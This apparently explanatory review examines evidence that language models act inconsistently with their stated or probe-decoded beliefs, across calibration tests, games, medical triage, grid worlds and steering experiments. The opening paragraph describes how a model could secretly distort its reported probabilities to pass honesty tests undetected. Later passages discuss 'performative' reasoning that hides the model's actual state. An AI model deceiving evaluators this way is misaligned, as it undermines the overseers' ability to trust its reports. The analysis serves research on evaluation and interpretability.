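For example, a model could secretly halve every probability it reports. The halved probabilities would keep the same order and carry the same information, so the model would pass both tests. If it diagnosed patients whenever its real belief exceeded 40%, a researcher would see an apparently honest agent with a threshold of 20% and would conclude that it considered a missed illness four times as bad as a false alarm, when it actually considered it 1.5 times as bad. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently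 sophisticated model could deceive them in this way.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model's decisions are good, either. A model that reports 30% for everyone and tosses a coin would pass. So would one that consistently diagnoses disease in the people it considers healthy, because the test allows any preferences, including perverse ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that rationality tests in general have this limit, because a model can satisfy all the axioms of expected utility even if its starting beliefs and utility function are both terrible.

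A model can reliably act on the probabilities it reports even if they are inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of diabetes for a patient of unknown weight. It also reports a 50% chance that the patient is obese, a 60% chance of diabetes if the patient is obese and a 20% chance if not. The last three figures imply a 40% chance of diabetes, so the four cannot all be right. Yamin, Tang and colleagues checked for this kind of inconsistency and found that language models were usually much less coherent than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently the best, and doing well on the tests of decisions did not guarantee coherence.

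### Putting the probability in front of the model

The follow-up also tested models that saw their own estimates before deciding. Yamin and colleagues first worked out which penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral best explained each model's decisions. They then counted how often each model's decision was the best response, given those penalties and the probability it reported. For GPT-5 at high reasoning, 74.6% of decisions were the best response.

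When asked directly what the costs should be, the models gave answers that were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5's decisions matched its stated costs in only 58.0% of cases at high reasoning and 24.2% at minimal reasoning. Some apparent gaps between belief and action may therefore be gaps between the values a model states and the values it acts on.

The researchers next added the probability from the separate conversation to the decision prompt, as an estimate from an unnamed source. They also re-estimated the costs. Consistency rose to 100% for GPT-5 at high reasoning, from 73.1% to 94.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 61.3% to 85.0% for Llama. This test is closer than the matrix game to the remedy of handing a model's inferred belief back as a given belief, because the number was the model's own, whether or not it was correct.

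The models also deferred less when given a probability, but the probability may not be the only reason. The original prompt ended with a sample answer in which the model could not decide, whereas the sample answer in the prompts that supplied a probability was that it could decide. Repeating the experiment with the same sample answer in both would separate the two effects.

Greater consistency can also make decisions worse. If the prompt gives 30% for all 100 patients in the example and the model acts on that number alone, it can no longer tell the sicker half from the healthier half. If it cannot defer, its lowest expected loss rises from 40 to 70.

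## Information inside the model that its answer does not use

In the diagnostic tasks, the models' decisions revealed information that their stated probabilities left out. Other researchers reported a wider mismatch in two studies from 2026, one with games and one with messages about patients. Using probes, they reported that a model's internal activity can contain an accurate answer that the model neither states nor acts on.

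### Reading an opponent's strategy at the moment of choice

Sobotka and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in games where the player must work out something hidden. In the simplest, the model repeatedly plays a two-action matrix game against an opponent who chooses A with a fixed but unknown probability. The prompt lists the payoffs and all past rounds, and the model must reply with a single letter. The researchers also used a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, a party game in which everyone gives one-word clues and one player, who doesn't know the secret word, tries to blend in.

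The researchers placed their probes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. They collected 4,000 matrix games, trained a probe on 65% of them to predict the opponent's strategy, and kept the rest for tuning and testing. To get the model's stated belief, they gave it the same game in a separate prompt and asked for the opponent's probabilities instead of a move.

The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of a matrix game (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone), an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe. They instead measured how closely the model's internal activity matched its representation of each candidate word.

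A probe might do some of the inference itself, for example by adding up past moves that the model has only stored. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw moves and payoffs. It did no better than chance at identifying the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was, so the models must have done some of that inference. But it predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, because that strategy is little more than a count of past moves. The study's main results on payoffs use the opponent's strategy, so the "internal belief" in those results could partly be a count computed by the probe rather than the model.

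The decoded beliefs also responded less to new moves as a game went on. In one version, the prompt gave the strategies of two possible types of opponent, and Bayes' rule determines how far each new move should shift the odds between them. Llama's internal belief shifted by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones. By round 10, the correlation between the models' actual updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. An inaccurate belief may therefore be the source of a poor choice late in a game.

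### What the decoded belief was worth

Suppose action A pays 8 if the opponent plays A and 1 if the opponent plays B, while action B pays 3 or 6. A probe reads from the model's internal activity that the opponent plays A with probability 0.3. The expected payoffs are:

A: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.1

B: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.1

The best response is B. The belief doesn't have to be precise, because B is better whenever the probability is below 0.5.

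Sobotka and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 games, using the belief they had decoded from each model. They compared the best response's expected payoff against the opponent's true strategy with that of the model's own play. For all three models, the best response earned more in about 95% of games. Llama's own play got only 34.4% of the way from random choice to optimal play, and the best response to its decoded belief closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs also beat the models' own play, so the shortfall does not depend on the probe.

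The researchers scored each model on the probabilities it gave to A and B, so a correct best response earns more than the model whenever the model gives the worse action any probability. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that the models nearly always chose wrongly. In the example, random play is worth 4.1 and optimal play 5.1. A model that gets 34.4% of the way from random to optimal play earns about 4.44, by playing B about 67% of the time. The researchers' conclusion did not change when they scored only each model's most likely action.

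A model can also lose payoff in these games without ignoring a belief. The researchers drew every payoff at random between 0 and 10, so in half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their sample prompt, for example, action A yields 4.2 or 4.4 and action B yields 9.6 or 7.9.

If the opponents' strategies are evenly spread, a player who ignores the opponent and picks the action with the higher average payoff gets about 87% of the way from random to optimal play, and achieves about 80% of the possible improvement over Llama's play. Using the decoded belief raises that to 96.2%. Llama could therefore have gained most of the payoff it missed without any belief about the opponent.

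### Steering and the letter A

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models used the decoded information by adding the probe's weights to the models' internal activity. This steering should make a model act as if its opponent favoured a particular action. They then compared the steered model's choices with those it made against an opponent who did favour that action. In the matrix games, steering brought the two sets of choices closer together in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Steering did no better than chance for gpt-oss in poker, or for the secret word in The Chameleon, where the probe was makeshift.

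The researchers conclude that the internal belief only weakly influences the choice. Given the payoffs, 70% may understate that influence. If half of the steering games, too, had one action that was better against every opponent, a sensible player should not have reacted to the steering in those games. If steering succeeded only at the chance rate there, it would have succeeded in about 90% of the others.

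The direction of the push also matters. For example, a model's internal activity might consist of two numbers. The first is higher for true statements than for false ones but also varies with the topic, and the second varies only with the topic. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels out the topic. The best way to make the model treat a statement as true is to raise only the first number. Steering with the probe's weights would also lower the second, as if the topic had changed.

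Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions between the best probe and the mean difference, which is the average internal activity for one class of text minus the average for the other. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

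For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's weights changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. The best steering direction was at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Sobotka and colleagues steered only along the probe's weights, so the weak effect they found could come from the choice of direction.

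They also found that Llama favoured the action labelled A, regardless of the opponent. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely from game to game when it was B. Swapping the labels showed that the model favoured the letter A, not the option listed first. This bias could account for much of the lost payoff. A model that gave the better action 0.9 when it was A and 0.44 when it was B would average 0.67, the same as in the example above.

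Putting the decoded belief into the prompt did not reliably improve play, although it changed the models' choices considerably and reduced the bias towards A. It may have helped so little because the models still had to work out what the belief implied. In the matrix game that GPT-4 played in 2023, it only had to compare two numbers once it was told the opponent's move. A model told, for example, that the opponent plays A with probability 0.3 had to do four multiplications, two additions and a comparison, and still had to answer with one letter. In half of the games, the better action also did not depend on the belief.

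### When the model can reason first

One could object that requiring a single-letter reply ruled out the reasoning the task calls for, since the models had to do all the arithmetic before producing their first word. Sobotka and colleagues consider the remaining work small, because it is a single comparison of expected payoffs from a table in the prompt. They also repeated the parts of the study that don't require access to internal activity with three closed models: GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned first.

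For GPT-5.4 mini, the best response to its own stated belief earned more than its actual play in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. Some increase is expected, because a random choice would be wrong half of the time with two actions and two thirds of the time with three, but not a threefold one. A more capable model can nearly close the gap between its stated belief and its play without written reasoning when it has only two actions to compare, but the gap widens when a third is added.

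These payoff results come from the one closed model that did not reason, so they only partly answer the objection. The evidence on reasoning is indirect. GPT-5.4 mini still had a letter bias, though towards B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did not. In the reasoning the researchers read, Claude estimated the opponent's strategy before choosing, so it produced for itself the belief that the researchers had put into the open-weight models' prompts. The experiments with internal activity therefore show what happens when a model answers immediately. Researchers have since edited a model's internal activity while it reasons about moves in a grid world.

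### Hazards in messages about patients

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger mismatch in medical triage, the task of picking out patients who need urgent attention. They used 400 short cases, half written by a doctor and half real messages from Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Doctors judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction or a risk of suicide.

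Qwen 2.5 7B assessed each case in free text, and a program searched the text for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. A probe trained on the model's internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtracted 45.1 from 98.2 and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does.

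AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 50% is chance. It measures how well the scores rank the cases and does not depend on the threshold for calling a case a hazard, whereas the 45.1% does. For example, a nurse could rank every hazard above every harmless case but raise the alarm for only the most urgent 45% of the hazards. Her AUROC would be 100%, and subtracting 45% would give a gap of 55 points, even though she lacks no information and is only being strict about when to raise the alarm.

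*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of questions about cause and effect, subtracts the accuracy of a model's answers from the accuracy of a probe on the same items. Basu and colleagues published enough figures to do the same for triage. Their best probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, while the model answered 281 of 400 correctly (70.25%), so the gap on this measure is 26 points.

Some of that gap comes from how the program read the answers. The model was prompted as an assistant to a care coordinator, so it often wrote advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the list of phrases didn't cover. A better list raised the share of hazards caught from 45.1% to 72.9%, so the model had flagged about half of the supposedly missed hazards in other words.

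The probe's score also may not show that the model recognised the hazards. Of the 200 cases that the doctor wrote, 132 were hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe that could only distinguish the doctor's writing from real messages would therefore classify 80% of the cases correctly and have an AUROC of about 83%. The researchers also averaged the internal activity over all the words of each case, and the resulting probe already had an AUROC of 96% at the first layer. The model has done little processing by then, so this probe may be picking up telltale words and style.

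### Attempts to correct the answers

Basu and colleagues then edited the models' internal activity to try to make them catch the hazards they had missed. They tested one method on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, each with a strength that a user can overwrite. For each case, they changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard. They tested the other methods on Qwen.

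One of these used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at once. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They held the top 20 at the level typical of hazards the model had caught, then at twice that level.

The study's two other methods, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", are almost the same, although the study presents them as different approaches. Both take the average internal activity for caught hazards, subtract the average for missed ones, and add the difference to the model's activity while it answers. One does this at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. The table shows their results alongside those of random edits.

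| Edit | Missed hazards now caught | Caught hazards now missed |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features fixed (both levels) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
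| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

On Steerling-8B, editing the hazard concepts worked best when they were switched off, but editing random concepts worked about as well, so the fixes were probably a side effect of disturbing the model. Edits made with the sparse autoencoder changed no outcomes, even with random features. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for these edits. The edits may also have been too weak to be a real test, and the autoencoder was poor, with an average of 1,455 features active on every word.

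Strong steering on Qwen did better than a random push. At strength 10, it corrected 19 wrong answers and made 4 correct answers wrong, but the researchers ran out of computing time to test a random push at that strength. They conclude that current methods for reading a model's internals do not provide a reliable way to correct its errors.

The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion. Many of the answers counted as misses were correct but used wording the program did not recognize, so an edit could count as a fix by changing "contact the provider" to "call your doctor". The steering direction may have captured that difference in wording, because the researchers built it by comparing answers the program had counted as catching a hazard with answers it had counted as missing one. The scores in the table also cover only cases with a hazard, so an edit that made the model raise the alarm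 for every patient would get a perfect score.

### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, August 2026) avoids the mismatch of measures by using AUROC throughout. The researchers gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the model's answer to an early step with a wrong one. A probe distinguished conversations with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 98% in all five setups. It worked even for types of error that the researchers had left out of its training.

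They then used the same probe to predict which planted errors would spoil a final answer that the model would otherwise have got right. Its AUROC was between 47% and 53%, which is no better than chance. The probe could reliably detect an error from the model's internal activity, but how strongly it detected the error did not predict whether the model would recover. The finding about recovery is uncertain because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, leaving few right answers for an error to spoil.

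Goel and colleagues also tried using the probe to trigger corrections. In one method, the model redid the previous step whenever the probe flagged an error. The probe then flagged errors in only 32% to 39% of the conversations with a planted error, down from at least 96%, but the answers hardly improved. On Qwen2.5-3B, redoing the step corrected 21 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong. Another method sampled four continuations and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe, which corrected 4 answers and made 1 wrong. Telling the model to recheck its work changed nothing.

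Removing the signal of an error did not remove the wrong answers, which suggests that the signal did not cause them. The models' weak arithmetic is a more likely cause, since a model that redoes a step may get it wrong again.

When Qwen3-4B reasoned at length before answering, the probe also detected errors just as well, but the share of correct answers after a planted error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. Accuracy on clean problems fell too, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so something other than the planted error must have disrupted the answers.

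### Whether decodable information is information the model uses

*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the difference between available and used information as well established, but researchers still disagree about what to conclude when a probe is right and the model is wrong. For example, in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), models had to choose among competing values. On the trials they got wrong, a probe of the final layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time. The paper takes this as evidence that the information was "present but not used".

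*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample to that inference. Suppose a model answers "no" to every question. It gives "no" a score of 0, and it gives "yes" a score of −1 when "yes" is right and −2 when it is not. A probe can recover the right answer every time the model is wrong. Anyone could also read the right answer from the score for "yes", so the information has reached the output. The model still answers wrongly when "yes" is right, because "no" always scores higher.

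Ravulapalli and Chadha tested for such a loss of information in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The prompt listed six pairs of words, added distracting text and then asked for the partner of one word. For 193 wrong answers, they compared a decoder that read the final internal activity with one that read only the model's scores for the possible answers. The decoder reading internal activity found the right word 14.0% of the time and the one reading scores found it 18.1% of the time, with no detectable difference in the quality of their predictions. The test was small, with only 20 training examples per word, so it could have missed a modest loss.

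They also steered the model towards the answer that a probe had decoded. This repaired 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size repaired 21. A model can therefore respond to a push along a direction that plays no part in its normal computation, so steering shows only that the added information can change the answer. To find out whether the model depends on that information, researchers have to remove or replace it and check whether the answer changes.

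Tests of this kind have had mixed results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes but is not a language model. Probes could read many features of the puzzles from the network's activations, but removing the directions the probes used hurt performance about as much as removing random directions.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found the opposite in language models that had to predict sequences produced by a hidden process. A probe could read the ideal belief about the hidden state from the models' internal activity, and replacing the part it read changed their predictions to match. The tasks may partly explain why steering worked here but was weak in the matrix games. The next item in such a sequence depends directly on the hidden state, whereas a player in a matrix game has to combine a belief with payoffs.

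Detecting a problem and acting on it can also depend on different directions in a model's internal activity. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that, in one model, one direction perfectly separated invented names from real ones from layer 5 onwards, but pushing the model's activity along that direction increased fabrication. A different direction controlled whether the model refused to answer, but it detected invented names only weakly. Across four models, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.20, where 1 would mean they were identical.

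Sobotka and colleagues accept that a probe cannot show what a model uses, but they argue that the model could easily use whatever their probes can read, because every later component begins by applying a linear calculation to the internal activity, just as the probes do. If the choice does not reflect that information, they say, the model has failed to turn available information into a good action, whichever part of the computation causes the failure. They also compare payoffs without changing the internal activity.

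This defence supports the claim that the models could have played better with the information they contained, but it doesn't show that they formed a belief about the opponent and then disregarded it. One of the study's results suggests that the models sometimes chose well without the belief the researchers were looking for. In the hardest version of the matrix game, the two possible types of opponent had different payoffs, and the model had to work out how each would play. The probes were least accurate in this version, yet Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. The researchers suggest that Llama may have reacted directly to the past moves and the payoffs.

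Part of the disagreement is about the word "belief". Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use its beliefs, but they treat this as a matter of degree, so the less a model uses a decoded estimate, the weaker the case for calling it a belief. Sobotka and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, because a game has a true answer to compare the estimate with. Under their definition, a probe can find a belief that the model never uses. Finding such a belief is weaker evidence of inconsistency than GPT-4's failures in the 2023 matrix game, where the model itself had stated the prediction.

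The dispute matters less if the goal is only to warn people. Basu and colleagues suggest running a probe alongside the model to flag cases for a person to review, which could work even if the model itself never used the information. They would first need to show that the probe can separate hazards from harmless messages when both come from the same source.

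## How a choice forms while the model reasons in a grid world

The experiments on internal beliefs mostly made the model answer immediately. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that reasons before it acts in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They read its internal activity before and after the reasoning, and measured which action it preferred at many points in between.

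OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model, moved a player one cell at a time through a 9-by-9 grid of text characters. A locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the player first had to walk over a key. On every turn, the prompt showed the whole grid, including the player's position, and stated whether the player held the key. The model reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. It could not see its earlier moves. The researchers recorded 200 games on the same layout, with 3,194 decisions in total.

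### Inferring values and splitting regret

Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's internal belief by training separate probes for the player's position, the key and the door. They applied the probes to the last three tokens of the prompt to estimate the belief before reasoning, and to the last three tokens of the reasoning to estimate the belief after it. Together, the probes gave a probability for each of the 142 possible situations.

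The best response also depends on how much the player values each situation, and the grid awards no points. The researchers therefore used inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the values that make a player's observed choices most likely. Their version assumes that a player in situation s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(g(sₐ)) / Σ_b exp(g(s_b))

Here sₐ is the situation that action a leads to, and g is the value of that situation. An action is about 2.7 times as likely as another if it leads to a situation worth one point more.

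Regret is the value a player loses by not taking the best action. Suppose a player thinks it is probably in cell 1 but may be in cell 2, and the moves have these illustrative values:

| | In cell 1 (60%) | In cell 2 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 2 | 3.8 |
| Right | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |

If the player moves right, it loses 3.8 − 2.2 = 1.6 compared with the best response to its belief, which is the belief-action gap. A player who knew the cell would go up in cell 1 and right in cell 2, for an expected value of 4.6, so knowing the cell is worth another 4.6 − 3.8 = 0.8. The total expected regret of moving right is 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4.

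In symbols, with E for the average over the believed situations and a for the action taken:

belief-action gap = max_b E[g(s_b)] − E[g(sₐ)]

value of knowing the state = E[max_b g(s_b)] − max_b E[g(s_b)]

Only the first part is a failure to act on the belief, because the second part comes from uncertainty and affects even a perfectly consistent player.

### A smaller gap and a blurrier belief

For comparison, the researchers also had the model choose a move without reasoning first. The table gives averages for all decisions and for situations that were not in the probes' training data. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities in a belief are, and is 0 for complete certainty.

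| | All, before reasoning | All, after | New situations, before | New situations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The belief-action gap fell by 43% over all decisions, although the decoded belief became less precise. In new situations, the position probe's prediction was within one step of the player 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without giving the model a more precise estimate of its situation.

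However, the gap can also narrow just because the belief becomes less certain. If the belief in the example changes from 60/40 to 50/50 and the player still moves right, the gap falls from 1.6 to 1.0, the value of knowing the state rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and total regret falls from 2.4 to 2.0. These changes go in the same direction as in the experiment, even though the player's move and values are the same. Evaluating the move chosen after the reasoning under the more certain belief from before it would show how much of the improvement comes from better choices.

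The blur may also arise because the last tokens of the reasoning carry less information about position when the model is about to name a direction. The model may not have become less certain of its position, since the grid was still in the context, where attention could reach it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had probed the same model in similar grids and found that reasoning shifted the model's internal activity away from the map and towards the next move.

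The inferred values are another weak point, because even a perfectly consistent player would show a gap if the researchers got its values wrong. In new situations, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning and 45.2% of those made after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because the values fit the moves made after reasoning better. The researchers also fitted the two sets of values separately, so a regret of 0.1 may not mean the same thing before and after reasoning.

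### Walking into a reported wall

Three mistakes give more direct evidence that the model had a belief it did not use. In each, the model tried to walk into a wall. When the researchers showed it the same grid in a separate prompt and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes.

These cases don't depend on probes or inferred values, and no reasonable set of values would favour a wasted move. But the researchers picked them as illustrations from a small set of failures, so they can't show how common the problem is. It may be rare, since in Arghal and colleagues' key-and-door grids the model reached the goal in every game and chose an optimal move 98.7% of the time. The separate question may also have prompted the model to check a wall it had not considered when it chose its move.

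### The commitment point

Okcu and colleagues tracked how a choice formed by cutting off the model's written reasoning at up to 80 points per decision and making it answer immediately. They took the most probable of the four moves as the model's preferred action at that point. They did this for 1,276 decisions from 95 games.

The commitment point is the earliest tested point in the reasoning after which the model's preferred action never changes. Its median position was 49% of the way through the reasoning. The model typically first mentioned a possible move at 30%, and the probability of its eventual choice stayed above 0.8 from 65% onwards. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled.

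In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the model announced its choice. The preferred action had nearly always settled by then. The median lead was 523 tokens, and the median length of the whole reasoning was 1,480 tokens. Part of this lead comes from the definition, because a sentence counted as the announcement only if no later sentence mentioned a different move. If a model settled on "up", wrote that down and then reconsidered "left", its announcement would be placed later in the reasoning.

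The model's default preference for "right" may explain some of the early commitments. In decisions where it eventually chose "right", it gave that move an average probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. The corresponding average for "up" or "down" was 0.14. Decisions for "right" settled 39% of the way through the reasoning, and those for "down" settled 61% of the way through. When the default move happens to be a good one, the preferred action can settle early even if the reasoning has contributed little.

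The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the model gave its eventual choice a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would still change at least once. By definition, the preferred action doesn't change after the commitment point, but the later text can still be useful if it checks the choice and could have overturned it.

### Changes of preference without changes in reported facts

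A model might change its preferred action because it has corrected a mistake about the grid. Okcu and colleagues tested this in 46 decisions by asking six questions after each sentence of the reasoning. Four were about walls next to the player, one was about the key and one was about the door.

The preferred action changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). The preference shifted from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers were correct throughout in 66 of those cases. It shifted from a worse move to an optimal one 182 times, so the changes were only slightly more likely to help than to harm. The accuracy of the answers barely changed around the commitment point, from 82.8% to 83.0%.

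These results make it unlikely that misreading a neighbouring wall usually caused the model's preference to change. Beliefs could still have played a part, because none of the six questions covered which way the goal lay or which route was shorter, and a player can know every neighbouring wall and still be wrong about the route. Counting right and wrong answers also misses smaller shifts in confidence. Even so, adding the reports to a statistical model improved its predictions of when an optimal preference was about to turn into a worse one.

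### Changing the text and changing the activations

The researchers next intervened in the reasoning, in one test combining the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. When they forced an answer, the borrowed reasoning influenced the model more than the grid did. The model gave the move from that reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made from the prompt only 0.13 to 0.17.

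In another test, they added a single sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's second choice. How often the model switched to that move depended on the probability it had been giving to its eventual choice:

| Probability of the eventual choice | Switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
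| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered.

The model had to answer immediately after the inserted sentence, without checking the claim. This makes a large difference. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, inserted a similar false correction at 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were right, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. Okcu and colleagues' result therefore shows that the text strongly affects the model's immediate answer. The model might have recovered if it could have looked at the grid again.

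Edits to the model's internal activity had much less effect. The researchers edited the activity at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, where they could decode how decided the model was. Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activity at those tokens with activity from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

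These failures are weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information. The researchers had decoded how settled the model's choice was, but the edits were meant to change which move it chose. The edits also left all the earlier reasoning in place for the model to read. Similar edits have failed even for information that a task clearly requires. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could decode the carried digits in a model doing addition. But in 64 pairs of sums, replacing the internal activity just before the relevant column never produced the answer that a changed carry should give. The model must have taken carries into account somehow to get such sums right, so the edits probably missed where or how it did so.

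Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are limited to one simple type of environment and the methods they tested. Because they used one small model and one layout, it is also hard to distinguish general features of reasoning from habits such as the preference for "right".

### An iterated game in which actions mostly follow beliefs

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) found a much closer connection between beliefs and actions. The study tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave the chance of another round as 70% each time.

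The best action depends on the opponent. A tit-for-tat player copies the model's previous move, so cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/0.3 = 10 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 0.7 × 1/0.3, or about 7.3. Against an opponent who always defects, cooperating earns nothing and defecting earns about 3.3.

After each sentence of the reasoning, the researchers measured how likely the model thought it was to be facing each type of opponent, and how likely the model was to defect. They ran 50 games against each of five opponents. The "grim" opponent cooperates until the model defects, then defects forever.

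| Opponent | Correctly identified, before → after reasoning | Probability of the best action, before → after | Belief settled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 0.27 → 0.83 | 40% of the reasoning |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 0.34 → 0.94 | 29% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 0.32 → 0.87 | 67% |
| Grim | 10% → 21% | 0.41 → 0.88 | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 0.71 → 0.35 | 88% |

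The model was generally more likely to choose the best action when it had identified the opponent. For every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. But the model didn't always need a correct belief to choose well. Defecting was usually right against the random and grim opponents, and the model tended to defect when it was unsure.

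Tit-for-tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made the model's choices worse. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended with the wrong belief about its opponent, it had held the correct one earlier in the same reasoning. Dropping the correct belief was sometimes reasonable, because a tit-for-tat opponent looks exactly like one who always defects if both players have defected in all ten visible rounds. Defecting is then the best response to the revised belief, even though it keeps both players defecting.

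The results for the grid and the game are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the opponent's type largely determines the best action in the game, while the state of a neighbouring wall seldom determines the best route through a grid. Okcu and colleagues might have found a closer connection if they had asked the model about routes.

The model's actions in the game also settled at a very different point, a median of 98% of the way through the reasoning. Some of this difference arises because Tirapongprasert and colleagues waited for the probability itself to stop moving away from its final value, which generally happens later than the last change in the preferred action. The tasks and models differ too, so neither 49% nor 98% is a general figure for when models settle on a choice.

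### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

Three other studies from 2026 looked at what happens after a model has settled on an answer, mostly using mathematics, logic and science questions.

Whether a model settles on an answer early depends partly on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and asked another model to judge whether the text so far had revealed an answer. On questions that mostly needed recall, the probe was often correct from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's probe started near chance and improved at about the same rate as the model reading the text. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when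 the model is already confident but the text does not show it.

In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 answers to the easier questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or above throughout. Signs of a change of mind, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these answers and 4.5% of the steps in the others. These signs are therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but they did not reliably appear close to changes in the probe's reading.

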